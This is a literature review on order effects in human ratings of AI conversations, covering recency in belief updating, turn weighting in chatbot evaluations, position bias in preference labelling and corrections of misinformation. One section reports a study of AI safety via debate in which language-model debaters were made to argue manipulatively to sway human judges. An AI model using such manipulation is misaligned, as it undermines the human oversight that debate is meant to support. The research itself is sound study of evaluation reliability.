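Answering early can also commit people to a view, which would weaken a recency effect. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a study in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict that affected their final one.

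### Auditors, physicians and mock jurors

Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, tested the model in four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. They used detailed audit scenarios because earlier tests had used simplified ones. In one experiment all the evidence was positive, and in another it was all negative. Order made no significant difference in either, as the model predicts.

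The other two experiments mixed positive and negative evidence, using two or four pieces. Order mattered in both when auditors gave a judgment after each piece, but in only one when they gave a single judgment at the end. Tubbs and colleagues took the results as support for the model, and the contrast between mixed and consistent evidence is good support. The single judgments at the end fit less well, because the model predicts recency in both experiments if detailed audit scenarios count as complex, and primacy if they count as simple.

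The formula for the size of the effect also has some support. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports larger recency effects when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as multiplying a by b would produce. The effects persisted after training.

According to *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012), Bergus and colleagues asked 315 physicians how likely it was that a woman had an infection. The average estimate started at 0.67. One group then saw her history and physical examination, which raised their estimate to 0.78, followed by her laboratory results, which lowered it to 0.51. The other group saw the laboratory results first, which lowered their estimate to 0.44, followed by the history and examination, which raised it to 0.59.

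Each group's first adjustment gives the strength of one kind of evidence, about +0.33 for the history and examination and −0.34 for the laboratory results (taking α and β as 1). With these values, the belief-adjustment formulas give final estimates of 0.51 and 0.63. The model gets the direction of the order effect right and one of the two values almost exactly, but it exaggerates the gap between them. Multiplying the odds instead gives 0.58 in both orders. Because this check uses only two group averages, we can't infer much from it about how any individual physician reasoned.

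Judging legal evidence is closer to reading a transcript. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado (2025) gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor wrongly convicted of killing her two sons. Participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, and the side that came first varied. Some gave a judgment after every piece, and others only after each set of four.

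Participants who judged every piece of evidence put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Their verdicts showed the same recency effect. Those who judged a whole set at a time showed no significant order effect, although Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts one for complex material like this. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that these participants may have built a single coherent story from the evidence, in which case the order of the two sides would matter little. They also acknowledge that eight pieces of evidence may not have been enough to overload anyone.

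In a second study, 93 people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and then read the other side's all at once. The final estimates were 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that could be chance. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency comes from processing the latest evidence step by step. That may be right, but with about 46 people in each order, the study would often fail to detect a standardised difference smaller than about 0.6. The first study is stronger evidence because it directly compared the two ways of answering and found that order effects differed between them.

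Participants also estimated how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent. Qiao and Lagnado used these answers to calculate how far each person's belief should have moved. The piece-by-piece judgments didn't differ significantly from the calculated ones at any stage, yet the final judgments depended on order. Small errors could have added up over eight steps. Or participants may have judged the same evidence to be stronger or weaker depending on what they had already read. This second possibility would be worrying for per-turn ratings, because the order effect would already be in the individual scores.

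Qiao and Lagnado list several older legal studies that found primacy and several that found recency. In one of the recency studies, Costabile and Klein (2005) moved a critical piece of incriminating evidence between the first witness and the last, and mock jurors gave more guilty verdicts when it came last. Recency can therefore appear in a judgment given at the end, even though it did not in Qiao and Lagnado's experiment.

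The recency in these experiments is better established than any explanation of it, and mechanisms other than contrast could also produce it. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* shows that recency also follows if people give too little weight to their existing beliefs each time they update. If someone keeps only 90% of the weight of earlier evidence at each update, then by turn 6 they give turn 1 about 59% of the weight they give turn 6. Unlike contrast, this should produce recency even when all the evidence agrees, as long as some pieces are stronger than others. The auditors showed no such effect, which somewhat favours contrast. In a study of 291 people judging fictitious criminal cases, *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* reports that a model based on the mathematics of quantum theory fitted the data better than two older models of order effects.

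### Which of these conditions resemble a rating task?

A whole-conversation rating is a single judgment made at the end. The ferry transcript is a short series of six replies, but the material is complex because each reply may run to several paragraphs. Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency here if some replies are good and others bad. Experiments only partly support that prediction. When participants gave their judgments at the end, recency appeared in one of the two mixed-evidence experiments with auditors and did not appear in Qiao and Lagnado's first study.

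When raters have to mark every reply before giving an overall score, as in one of the procedures Smith and colleagues compared, the task is more like the conditions in which recency effects appeared most reliably.

Raters' motivation may matter too. *Primacy/Recency Effects*, an encyclopedia entry on persuasion, links order effects to tiredness and a low sense of personal responsibility. Another reference entry, on the *serial position effect*, reports that primacy is stronger when an issue is relevant or familiar to people, and that recency is more likely when it is less so. On that account, a paid rater reading about a stranger's ferry near the end of a shift is more likely to favor the last turn, while the user who has to catch the ferry might judge the same conversation more by how it began.

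Early replies may weigh more than late ones in transcripts with dozens of replies. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to become less sensitive to new evidence over a long series, so a rater fifty replies into a debugging session may have settled on a view of the chatbot long before the end. A false answer at turn 2 could then lower the rating more than the same answer at turn 50.

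## Do later turns weigh more in ratings of AI conversations?

Three studies of rated conversations report that late turns influence the overall rating more than early ones, and research on web searches has found something similar. All of this work concerns quality or satisfaction, not honesty. It is also mostly correlational, and none of the conversation studies tested whether moving a turn changed the rating.

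### Small talk with chatbots

In 2022, Smith and colleagues ran their regression on conversations with four versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook AI Research built for small talk. The main version had 2.7 billion parameters. The others were the same model without a minimum reply length, a version with 90 million parameters, and a version trained on Reddit posts but not further trained on dialogue.

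Crowdworkers played a character while chatting with one bot at a time. They marked whether each of its six replies was engaging, human-like or interesting, then scored the bot from 1 to 5 on similar questions at the end. Each bot had about 68 rated conversations, for a total of roughly 270.

The coefficients were generally larger for later replies. Smith and colleagues suggest that workers may have remembered recent turns more strongly when they gave the final score, but differences between the bots could also have produced the pattern. On the preference question, the share of replies marked positive ranged from 67% to 74% across the bots at turn 1. At turn 6, it was 46% for the Reddit-only bot and 64% to 72% for the others. The Reddit-only bot also had the lowest final score, 3.3 compared with about 4 for the others.

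In the pooled data from all four bots, a bad mark at turn 6 therefore suggests that the worker was talking to the worst bot, whereas one at turn 1 barely does. If the worst bot had faults that the marks on single replies missed, this alone could make the coefficient for turn 6 large. Analysing each bot separately avoids the problem but leaves only about 68 conversations per bot for estimating six coefficients.

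Raters may have good reason to discount the opening. When workers chose which of two bots' replies they preferred at every turn, the main bot beat the smaller one on only 26% of first turns but 52% of later turns. Smith and colleagues think it did badly at first because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often. Leaving out the first turn raised the main bot's win rate in all nine of their comparisons (three pairs of bots on three questions). If greetings are weak evidence of a chatbot's quality, raters are sensible to mostly ignore them, even though a regression would then show larger coefficients for later turns.

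Smith and colleagues also tested which rating procedure could best tell the bots apart. The table shows how often the main bot won on overall preference:

| The main bot compared with | Choice at every turn | Choice between whole conversations | Marks on every reply | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bot, no minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller bot | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
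| Reddit-only bot | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

For the turn-by-turn methods, Smith and colleagues left out the opening turns and combined the rest into one verdict per conversation. For the last two columns, workers saw one bot at a time, so those win rates come from repeatedly drawing ratings of each bot at random and comparing them.

No procedure was best every time. Choosing at every turn was by far the most sensitive to the Reddit-only bot's faults. The main bot's win rate was 93% with this procedure and 70% when people read two finished conversations. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation and easier to miss in a transcript.

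This result is a little hard to reconcile with a strong recency effect among readers. The Reddit-only bot got worse as its conversations went on, so readers who gave the last turns extra weight should have found it especially easy to reject. They may still have had such a bias, but it can't have been strong enough to make up for their overlooking the bot's faults.

In a 2021 study of longer conversations, Ghazarian and colleagues at Amazon also reported that turns in the latter part of a dialogue had more effect on overall scores. Their data included 687 conversations between real users and a spoken chatbot, averaging 11.7 turns; 87 conversations with paid testers, averaging 14.5; and written chats of about eight turns. They stated the finding in one line, without coefficients, and didn't specify whether it applied to the users who held the conversations, the annotators who read them, or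 both.

That omission matters because the average of the annotators' marks for single replies matched their own overall ratings much better (a correlation of 0.50) than it matched the users' (0.16). Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) report these figures in *What is wrong with you?* for a chatbot that people talked to through Alexa. If the gap arose because users forgot the early parts of the conversation, their ratings should depend more on the end.

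But the annotators also worked from written transcripts and couldn't hear the users' tone of voice. When Ghazarian and colleagues instead averaged an automatic measure of how positive the users sounded, based on both voice and wording, the correlation with the users' ratings rose to 0.38. Like the average of the annotators' marks, this average weights every turn equally, so much of the gap between users and annotators may have nothing to do with order.

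These Alexa conversations ended when the user asked to stop. Some users presumably quit because the chatbot had just said something irritating. Those conversations would have a bad last turn and probably a bad rating, so late turns would predict ratings well even if users weighed every turn equally. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the length of each conversation at six replies.

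### Film recommendations and web searches

When people want something specific from a conversation, the ending often shows whether they got it. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, had 32 crowdworkers read 40 dialogues about choosing a film. The recommender in each dialogue was a person, although the rating questions called it a system.

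Five workers read each dialogue. They rated three hand-picked replies for relevance and interest, then moved to a new page to rate the whole dialogue, including an overall impression from 1 to 5. They couldn't go back and change the reply ratings to match their overall ratings, though the same person still gave both.

Siro and colleagues report that a film suggestion the user accepted in the final turn had more weight in the overall impression than one accepted in an earlier turn, but they give no coefficient. Workers also explained their overall rating in their own words, and 10.8% of the comments mentioned success in the last interaction. One worker wrote that the system "finally recommends a good movie at the very end".

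The workers judged more than half of the dialogues inefficient, meaning that the recommender hadn't made a suitable suggestion within the first three exchanges. But about 64% of those dialogues still counted as satisfactory overall. The comments suggest that workers didn't mind the extra turns as long as the user eventually got a suggestion.

This is hard to call a bias, because readers learn in the final turn whether the user got a film. Workers rated only three selected replies per dialogue, so the study can't show how they weighed the full sequence.

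The same issue arises in web search, where people often make a series of queries, called a session, to answer one question. *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation* (Chen, Dou and Mao, 2024) describes how some researchers came to give later queries more weight. An older measure of search quality gave them less. Liu and colleagues then found a recency effect in users' satisfaction with whole sessions, and argued that later queries should get more weight instead. Zhang and colleagues built measures on that principle, and these matched users' satisfaction more closely than the alternatives they tested.

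A formula can match people's ratings without describing how people arrive at them. Chen and colleagues proposed a measure with nearly the opposite emphasis, which gives a relevant document less credit the more text the user has to read before reaching it. They reason that a better search engine would have satisfied the user sooner. They report that this measure, too, correlates well with satisfaction.

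The sessions were also very short. One of the datasets Chen and colleagues used, with satisfaction ratings for 994 sessions, averaged 3.4 queries per session. Searchers usually stop because they have found what they wanted or given up, so the last query in such a short session provides most of the information about whether the search worked.

### The case for early turns

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, a set of tests for AI models in long conversations, state that early turns have a disproportionate influence on how people perceive an interaction. They cite *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025), but that study doesn't show this. It is large and concerns a recent AI assistant, so such a finding would have been strong evidence.

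Gooding and Grefenstette collected about 2,100 conversations, averaging 8.7 turns, on tasks ranging from troubleshooting to brainstorming. Participants rated their own satisfaction on a five-point scale, but nobody scored the individual replies. The researchers converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to be similar for messages with similar meanings, and measured the distances between them. They used the distance from the first prompt to the first reply as a measure of the opening's relevance, and the average distance between neighbouring messages as a measure of how erratic the conversation was.

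The closest evidence that early turns weigh more is that satisfaction held steady when the first reply strayed slightly from the prompt but fell when the reply strayed past a certain point. This shows that a bad opening can lower satisfaction, but not that it does so more than a bad ending.

Gooding and Grefenstette then looked at the first reply and the rest of the conversation together. Satisfaction was lowest when an erratic conversation followed a relevant first reply, which they call a "Broken Promise" effect. It was highest when a very steady conversation followed a distant first reply.

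The low point is expected if later turns weigh more, or if people dislike having their hopes raised. The high point is harder to explain. Neither a weighted average of the turns nor the belief-adjustment model described earlier can produce it, because in both a worse start can never lead to a better final score. Gooding and Grefenstette attribute it to users rewarding a system for recovering from an early error. If so, people respond to whether the conversation is getting better or worse, as well as to the quality of its parts.

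Also, many of the first replies that were distant in meaning from the user's request may not have been errors. If a user asks for help planning a holiday, for example, a question about their budget may be somewhat distant from the request but still be the right reply.

Other results suggest that distance is a poor measure of quality. Satisfaction tended to be higher when the assistant's final reply was further from the user's stated goal, and when the last part of the conversation was more erratic. It also tended to be higher when replies moved closer to the user's latest prompts over time, but also when they moved away from the original goal. Perhaps satisfied users often went on to discuss something else. Whatever the reason, these distances can't be used to score turns as good or bad, so the study can't show which turns matter more.

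The scoring in *Enjoy Your Talk* does little to favour early turns either. In the main results, the first two turns get 10% of the weight each and the remaining turns share the other 80%. In a ten-turn dialogue, every turn therefore gets 10%, as in an ordinary average. If the dialogue ends after five turns, the last three get about 27% each. The benchmark uses simulated users and model judges, so it has no human ratings that could test the claim about early turns.

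### A null result from Delft

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Modelling retrospective evaluation of situational interdependence in conversations*, Uno (2024) found no sign of the peak-end rule in people's judgments of their conversations.

The conversations were three-minute video calls between two people who were each looking for a partner for a later task. Afterwards, they answered questions about the situation, such as whether their interests conflicted and who had more power. They didn't rate how good the conversation was.

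The data included no ratings made during the calls, so Uno used a small language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, to estimate them. The model read the transcript up to each utterance and answered the questionnaire as if it were the speaker. Uno then applied the peak-end rule by averaging the highest and last estimates, and checked how well that average predicted the speaker's actual answers.

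The peak-end predictions were considerably worse than guessing the average answer for everybody. Their average R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than that guess, ranged from −0.17 to −0.51 across the five parts of the questionnaire. A more flexible version, which learned how much weight to give the peak and the end, scored about −0.01 to −0.02.

The most likely cause of this failure is the language model. Uno found that it often gave the same answer to a question throughout a call, whatever the speakers said. When he showed it the entire conversation and asked for one final judgment, its answers were again less accurate than always guessing the average. Even a rule that correctly described people's judgments would probably have failed when combining estimates this poor. The thesis is therefore very weak evidence against the peak-end rule, even for video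 calls.

### Why the results may differ

These studies provide some evidence that later turns weigh more and very little that early turns do. But the studies differ in ways that could change the answer.

These studies differ in whether the raters took part in the conversations. Smith and colleagues' regression and Gooding and Grefenstette's study used ratings from participants, while Siro and colleagues used ratings from readers. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of rater on 1,131 Chinese-language conversations, in which one person looked for information and another played an AI system. The person looking for information rated every answer and the whole conversation, and three outside readers then did the same.

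When two readers gave a conversation the same score and the third disagreed, the user's own score matched the majority 48% of the time and the third reader's 37% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from confusion between the top two grades, "satisfactory" and "highly satisfactory". When Chu and colleagues merged those grades, the figures were 68% and 22%.

Chu and colleagues' comparison shows that readers and users are unreliable substitutes for each other, but not whether they weigh the turns differently. A difference in weighting is plausible, because readers can scroll back and users have dealt with the consequences of each reply. A user who spent ten minutes following bad instructions from turn 2 may hold them against the assistant longer than a reader who read them in a few seconds.

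The last turn can also be a better guide to the overall rating without any bias in the rater, because how a conversation is going affects when the user ends it. When a searcher stops after finding the answer, or a bored user walks away from a chatbot, the last turn is as good or bad as the session. Chu and colleagues found that modeling when users continue or end a conversation improved their predictions of satisfaction from readers' turn ratings, which suggests that when users stop helps indicate how satisfied they are.

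Length probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement, because all of these conversations were fairly short. Amazon's paid testers had the highest average, at 14.5 turns. Hogarth and Einhorn expected early evidence to gain weight in series of more than about a dozen items. These studies barely reach that range, so they don't show how people would weigh the turns in a debugging session with fifty replies.

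The question raters are asked also matters. Someone asked how satisfied they are just after finishing a task may reasonably answer based on their situation at that point. Smith and colleagues' workers had no task to complete, so success at the end is a less convincing explanation for their result than for Siro and colleagues'. Forgetting, differences between the bots and uninformative greetings remain plausible explanations for Smith and colleagues' result.

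These explanations imply different patterns in honesty ratings. If late turns weigh more in quality ratings only because they show whether the task succeeded, the effect should largely disappear when raters understand that they are judging honesty. If raters forget early turns, the effect should appear in honesty ratings too, and a falsehood at turn 2 would lower the rating less than the same falsehood at turn 6.

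## Does the response seen or heard last gain an advantage?

If people's ratings favour whatever they met most recently, people comparing two replies to the same prompt should favour the second. Researchers can test this easily by showing the replies in both orders. The best-controlled study found a small advantage for the second reply. When people judged debates between AI systems, however, they more often sided with the system that spoke first. None of these studies collected honesty ratings.

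### Two replies to one prompt

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators usually compared each pair of language-model replies. They scored both replies on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then recorded which was better and by how much. After the researchers combined the labels for each pair, Response 2 was ahead in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. The rest had no clear winner.

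With roughly 9,100 pairs, the 5.1-point gap in favor of Response 2 is far too large to be due to chance. Most of it came from slight preferences, which favored Response 2 in 18.5% of pairs and Response 1 in 14.8%.

Wang and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, or the reply that annotators saw later may have made a stronger impression. They didn't show the same pairs in reverse order, so they can't tell which is right. The separate helpfulness scores fit both explanations. Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of pairs and Response 1 in 33.9%. Stronger models would produce this gap, but annotators who favoured the later reply might also have scored it more generously.

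The follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, is some evidence against recency because its average preference was almost exactly zero. If annotators generally favoured the later reply, that dataset should have leaned the same way, unless better replies happened to come first. But the two projects may have differed in other ways that affected the result.

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) mainly studied model judges, but they also recruited 75 crowdworkers to compare language models' answers to general questions. Each worker judged 15 pairs in both orders, making 30 choices in total. The researchers told them to open one answer first and then the other.

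On average, workers chose the same position both times in 20% of pairs. Koo and colleagues seem to have reported only the more common direction, without saying whether it was first or last. Someone choosing at random would pick the first answer both times in 25% of pairs and the second both times in another 25%, so the workers were at least more consistent than chance.

This isn't enough to show whether either position had an advantage, because that depends on how often workers picked the other position both times. Workers may also have remembered their earlier choice when the same pair came up again, which would hide some of the bias.

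### Reading and listening

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of recency. The study used 100 prompts, each with two replies, from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and 21 language models. One group of participants read the replies, and another heard them in a synthetic voice. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text, then received the two replies one after the other, in varying order. They scored each reply from 1 to 100 on a slider that didn't show the number. The analysis included 94 participants, most of whom rated 20 pairs.

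Listeners scored replies about 2.6 points higher when they came second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 4.7. The estimated advantage was about half a point larger for readers, but that difference could easily be chance. Its interval runs from 2.4 points smaller for readers to 3.4 points larger, so the recency effect could be quite a bit weaker or stronger in text than in speech without this study detecting it.

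A shift of 2.6 points would rarely overturn a clear preference. When participants named a winner, the median gap between their two scores was 34 points for text and 20 for audio. When they called a tie, the gap averaged between 3 and 4. Order could therefore change the result of a near-tie, perhaps more often in audio, where people chose winners by smaller margins.

Broukhim and colleagues also measured how reliable the ratings were. They used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the ratings differ only because the replies do and close to 0 if they mostly reflect differences between raters and random variation. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average over k raters is

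reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The figures for three raters below come from applying this formula to the single-rater results.

| Raters per reply | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Three (calculated) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| About nine | 0.81 | 0.74 |

By the standards that Broukhim and colleagues use, reliability is poor with one rater and moderate with three or four. With nine, it is good for audio and nearly good for text. The apparent advantage for audio could be due to chance.

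Adding raters doesn't remove an order effect. If nine people all hear reply B second, their average will be more precise than one person's score, but B will still have its 2.6-point advantage. If researchers use each order equally often, the advantage cancels out in the average, although some extra disagreement between individuals remains.

Readers and listeners also often preferred different replies. The same reply had the higher average score in both groups for only 53 of the 100 prompts, close to what chance would give. The groups disagreed on 68% of the prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of the others. Labels for a voice assistant may therefore need to come from people who have heard its replies.

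### Two sides of a debate

Some researchers have proposed training AI systems through debate, with two systems arguing for different answers and a person picking the winner. They hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this idea in which 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story.

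Language models wrote the debates, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The sides took turns over six speeches. Each gave its version of events, then made its accusation, and finally replied to the other side. In most debates, the experimenters had one side argue manipulatively, for example by using unnecessary jargon. Seventy-two people read the other debates, which had no such manipulation.

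People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. This means about 61% of all participants sided with the first speaker, as did 71% of those who read an unmanipulated debate. The second speaker always spoke last, so a simple recency effect would have favored that side.

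Liu and colleagues argue that they can estimate the effect of speaking order without confounding because they balanced it. But they used only four stories. The side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two and always second in the other two, so any difference between the stories could look like an effect of speaking order.

Among the 242 participants whose explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the other two. If order made no difference and the stories only varied in difficulty, the two easiest would both land in the first pair by chance one time in six. The very small p-value in the paper comes from treating the participants as independent and doesn't account for this possibility.

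On the other hand, the first pair doesn't seem to have been easier. The stories came from a website where readers vote on whether each suspect is guilty. Among readers who voted on the culprit, 82% and 58% voted guilty in the two stories where the accuser spoke first in the experiment, and 66% and 88% did in the other two. Liu and colleagues also gave the unmanipulated debates to six language models. The models were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the first pair and 8 of 12 on the second.

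Neither comparison is ideal. The website's readers saw the whole story, while participants in the experiment knew only what the debaters told them, and the models may have had their own position bias. A first-speaker advantage still seems more likely than not, but four stories are too few to estimate its size well. Running each debate in both orders would give a much better estimate.

### Why might the direction differ?

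Broukhim and colleagues found a recency effect in both speech and text. Someone with two responses on the screen can look back at the first, while a listener has to remember it or play it again. This difference would explain recency in speech and a weaker effect, or none, in text, but it doesn't explain the recency they found in text. The debates were also written, and participants sided with the first speaker even though they could reopen earlier speeches.

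Whether people return to the first reply may matter more. Participants in the audio group replayed the first reply after hearing the second in only 23% of trials, and readers may have been just as reluctant to reread it. Neither group saw the replies side by side, so the study can't show whether that layout removes the bias.

A debate's opening may also have an unusually strong influence because it introduces the whole case. In the detective debates, the first speaker chose which facts readers learned first, and readers could then judge the other side's account against that version. Similarly, in the brand experiment described earlier, whichever of the two brands people favoured early usually won. In an ordinary comparison of chatbot replies, the user's prompt has already set the topic and both replies answer it independently, so the first reply has less chance to shape how people understand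 the second.

How people give their judgments could also matter. Broukhim and colleagues asked people to score each reply, while the debate participants gave one verdict after reading everything. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, that difference could produce recency in one study and primacy in the other, but only if the debate's six speeches about motives and alibis count as simple material, which is doubtful.

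These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differed in many ways at once. Researchers could ask people to compare the same two chatbot replies, with some people scoring each reply and others only saying which is better. If the second reply gained an advantage only when people scored each one, the judging method would be the likely cause.

### The previous item in the queue

A rater's score may also depend on the item they rated just before. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) reports signs of this in three crowdsourced datasets. Annotators could become more or less likely to repeat the label they had just given, and a low-quality item could raise or lower the next item's score.

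They looked for these effects using autocorrelation, which measures how closely each label is related to the one before it. When a rater sees items in random order, a good item is about equally likely to follow a good or a bad one, so any relationship between that rater's consecutive scores probably comes from the rater. But pooling scores from different raters can create a false pattern, because a lenient rater gives many high scores in a row and a strict one gives many low scores.

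Suppose a rater gives chatbot conversations an average honesty score of 3.5. If the average rises to 3.8 for conversations rated right after one full of invented facts, the rater is judging the next chatbot more kindly by contrast. If it falls to 3.2, the bad conversation has made the rater more suspicious of the next one. If half the raters react each way, the average effect is zero, but the order of the queue still adds noise to everyone's scores.

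Beck, Eckman and colleagues, in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, also found that annotators' labels for hate speech and offensive language in tweets changed with the order in which they saw the tweets. The previous item need not be the only cause of a change over a batch, because annotators may also get tired or get better at the task.

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, the source of the contrast effect mentioned earlier, two annotators rescored 250 texts after four months. The correlations between each person's old and new scores were only 0.58 and 0.42. Low correlations aren't surprising, since annotators had originally disagreed sharply on most of these texts. The order in which the texts appeared may explain some of the change, but so could a different mood or a new understanding of the scale.

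Broukhim and colleagues found no general rise or fall in ratings over 20 pairs, even though participants worked faster as they went. This makes tiredness less of a concern in a session of that length. The result doesn't rule out an effect of the previous item, which could raise some scores and lower others without changing the average over time.

Contrast between neighbours also can't explain why the second reply in a pair did better on average. A poor first reply would make the second look better, but a good one would make it look worse. If each reply appears in each position equally often, these effects should roughly cancel out. The 2.6-point advantage needs some other cause, such as raters remembering the second reply more clearly.

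The order of the questions about a single item can matter too. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites a study in which annotators marked 40.0% of tweets as offensive when they answered questions about hate speech and offensive language on one screen. The figure was 33.8% in one version that changed the order of the questions. Raters might likewise score a chatbot's honesty differently if they score its helpfulness first.

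The same review notes that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording and order than factual ones. Asking whether the chatbot ever gave the wrong ferry time might therefore produce steadier answers than asking how honest it seemed.

### From candidates to turns

The advantage that Broukhim and colleagues found would be about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. If a late falsehood lowered honesty ratings by that much more than an early one, an experiment would need nearly 1,600 raters per group to detect the difference reliably, assuming a standard deviation of 1 point and one rating per person. Broukhim and colleagues needed far fewer people because each participant scored many replies in both positions.

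But the effect of turn order could easily be larger. When people compare two replies, they have just seen or heard both and have to score each one. A rater who gives the ferry conversation a single score has read four more replies since the false answer at turn 2, and did not have to score that answer separately. If forgetting causes recency effects, there is much more opportunity for it here.

The debates are more like a transcript, with six messages followed by one verdict. If the debate participants had given the last speech half the weight, as in the earlier example, and split the rest equally among the other five, the second speaker's three speeches would have carried 70% of the weight and the first speaker's 30%. Such a strong recency effect is hard to reconcile with the finding that 61% of people sided with the first speaker.

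People judging a debate, though, choose between two accounts, and the first can affect how they interpret the second. A rater judging one chatbot has no rival account to compare it with. An ordinary chat may also open with only a greeting, which gives the rater little basis for an impression.

Queue effects may matter more when raters score every reply, because the replies then form a queue of their own. A rater who notices a wrong ferry time at turn 2 might mark down a packing list at turn 3 out of suspicion, or score it more generously because it seems so much better by comparison. To test this, an experimenter could show some raters the packing list after a correct ferry time and others the same list after a wrong one. If raters judge the list on its own merits, its score should be the same in both groups.

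## Does a later correction outweigh an earlier falsehood in people's minds?

A correction usually outweighs the falsehood it corrects, at least while both are fresh in people's minds, but the falsehood can keep some influence. How much depends on what people are judging. After someone reads the ferry conversation, a researcher could measure their belief about the ferries by asking when the last boat leaves, their trust in the chatbot by asking whether they would rely on it for another timetable, or their judgment of its conduct by asking whether it was honest.

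A correction can change what a reader believes without restoring their trust in the chatbot. For example, a reader might accept a corrected boat departure time but never ask the chatbot about timetables again. Psychologists have studied how corrections affect belief for decades, and some newer work examines trust in machines that make mistakes. But no published experiment appears to have compared people's honesty ratings of the same AI transcript with and without a correction.

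### The warehouse fire

The continued influence effect is the finding that corrected misinformation still affects people's reasoning. Many experiments on it use a story about a warehouse fire, as Johnson and Seifert did in 1994. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) described the procedure in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* and repeated it online with the same story.

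Participants read 15 short messages about a warehouse fire, one at a time, and can't go back. The sixth implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders played a part in the fire. For one group, the thirteenth message corrects this by saying that there were no such materials in the warehouse. A second group never gets the correction and instead reads that the injured firefighters have left hospital. Many experiments of this kind also include a group that never reads about the paint and cylinders.

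Everyone then answers questions that don't mention the falsehood, such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers count how many answers rely on the paint and cylinders. The correction helped if the corrected group relies on them less than the uncorrected group, but the falsehood still had some influence if the corrected group relies on them more than the group that never read about them. Further questions check that people remember the story and noticed the correction.

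In most experiments, the corrected group falls between the other two, but sometimes it does no better than the uncorrected group. People can rely on the falsehood even when they remember the correction. They may agree that there were no gas cylinders and a minute later blame the explosions on gas. Someone who has read the ferry conversation might know that the last boat leaves at six and still suggest a seven o'clock dinner on the island.

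In Connor Desai and Reimers' online version, with 78 participants, people who got the correction mentioned the paint and cylinders less often than people who didn't. This confirms that the correction worked, but because every group read the falsehood, the experiment can't show how much the falsehood still influenced people after they were corrected.

### How much survives?

Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not, on average, entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Its correlation had a magnitude of 0.05, equivalent to a standardised difference of about 0.1 if the groups are equal in size.

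Corrections themselves have a much larger effect. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 tests and found a correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and believing the misinformation less, or a standardised difference of about 0.75. The correlation was 0.48 for falsehoods researchers made up and only 0.14 for ones already circulating. The ferry conversation is closer to the made-up cases, because few raters have an opinion about the last ferry from an island they have never visited.

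Researchers still disagree about how well corrections work against false claims about science. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler and colleagues, 2025) disputes an earlier meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracin. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in December 2025, along with a reply by Chan and Albarracin (2025).

The averages also hide differences between corrections. Walter and Tukachinsky found that a correction works better when it comes from the source of the misinformation, which gives a chatbot that corrects itself an advantage. Corrections work less well if people heard the falsehood several times first, if it came from a credible source, or if a lot of time passed before the correction. If the plans in turns 3 and 4 of the ferry conversation had both relied on an eight o'clock boat, the user would have seen the false time three times before turn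 5, and the same correction would probably have been less effective.

### Why a corrected falsehood lingers

*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) describes two main explanations for why a falsehood can still influence people after it is corrected. One is a failure of retrieval. When people are asked about the fire, they remember the gas cylinders but not the later message that corrected this detail.

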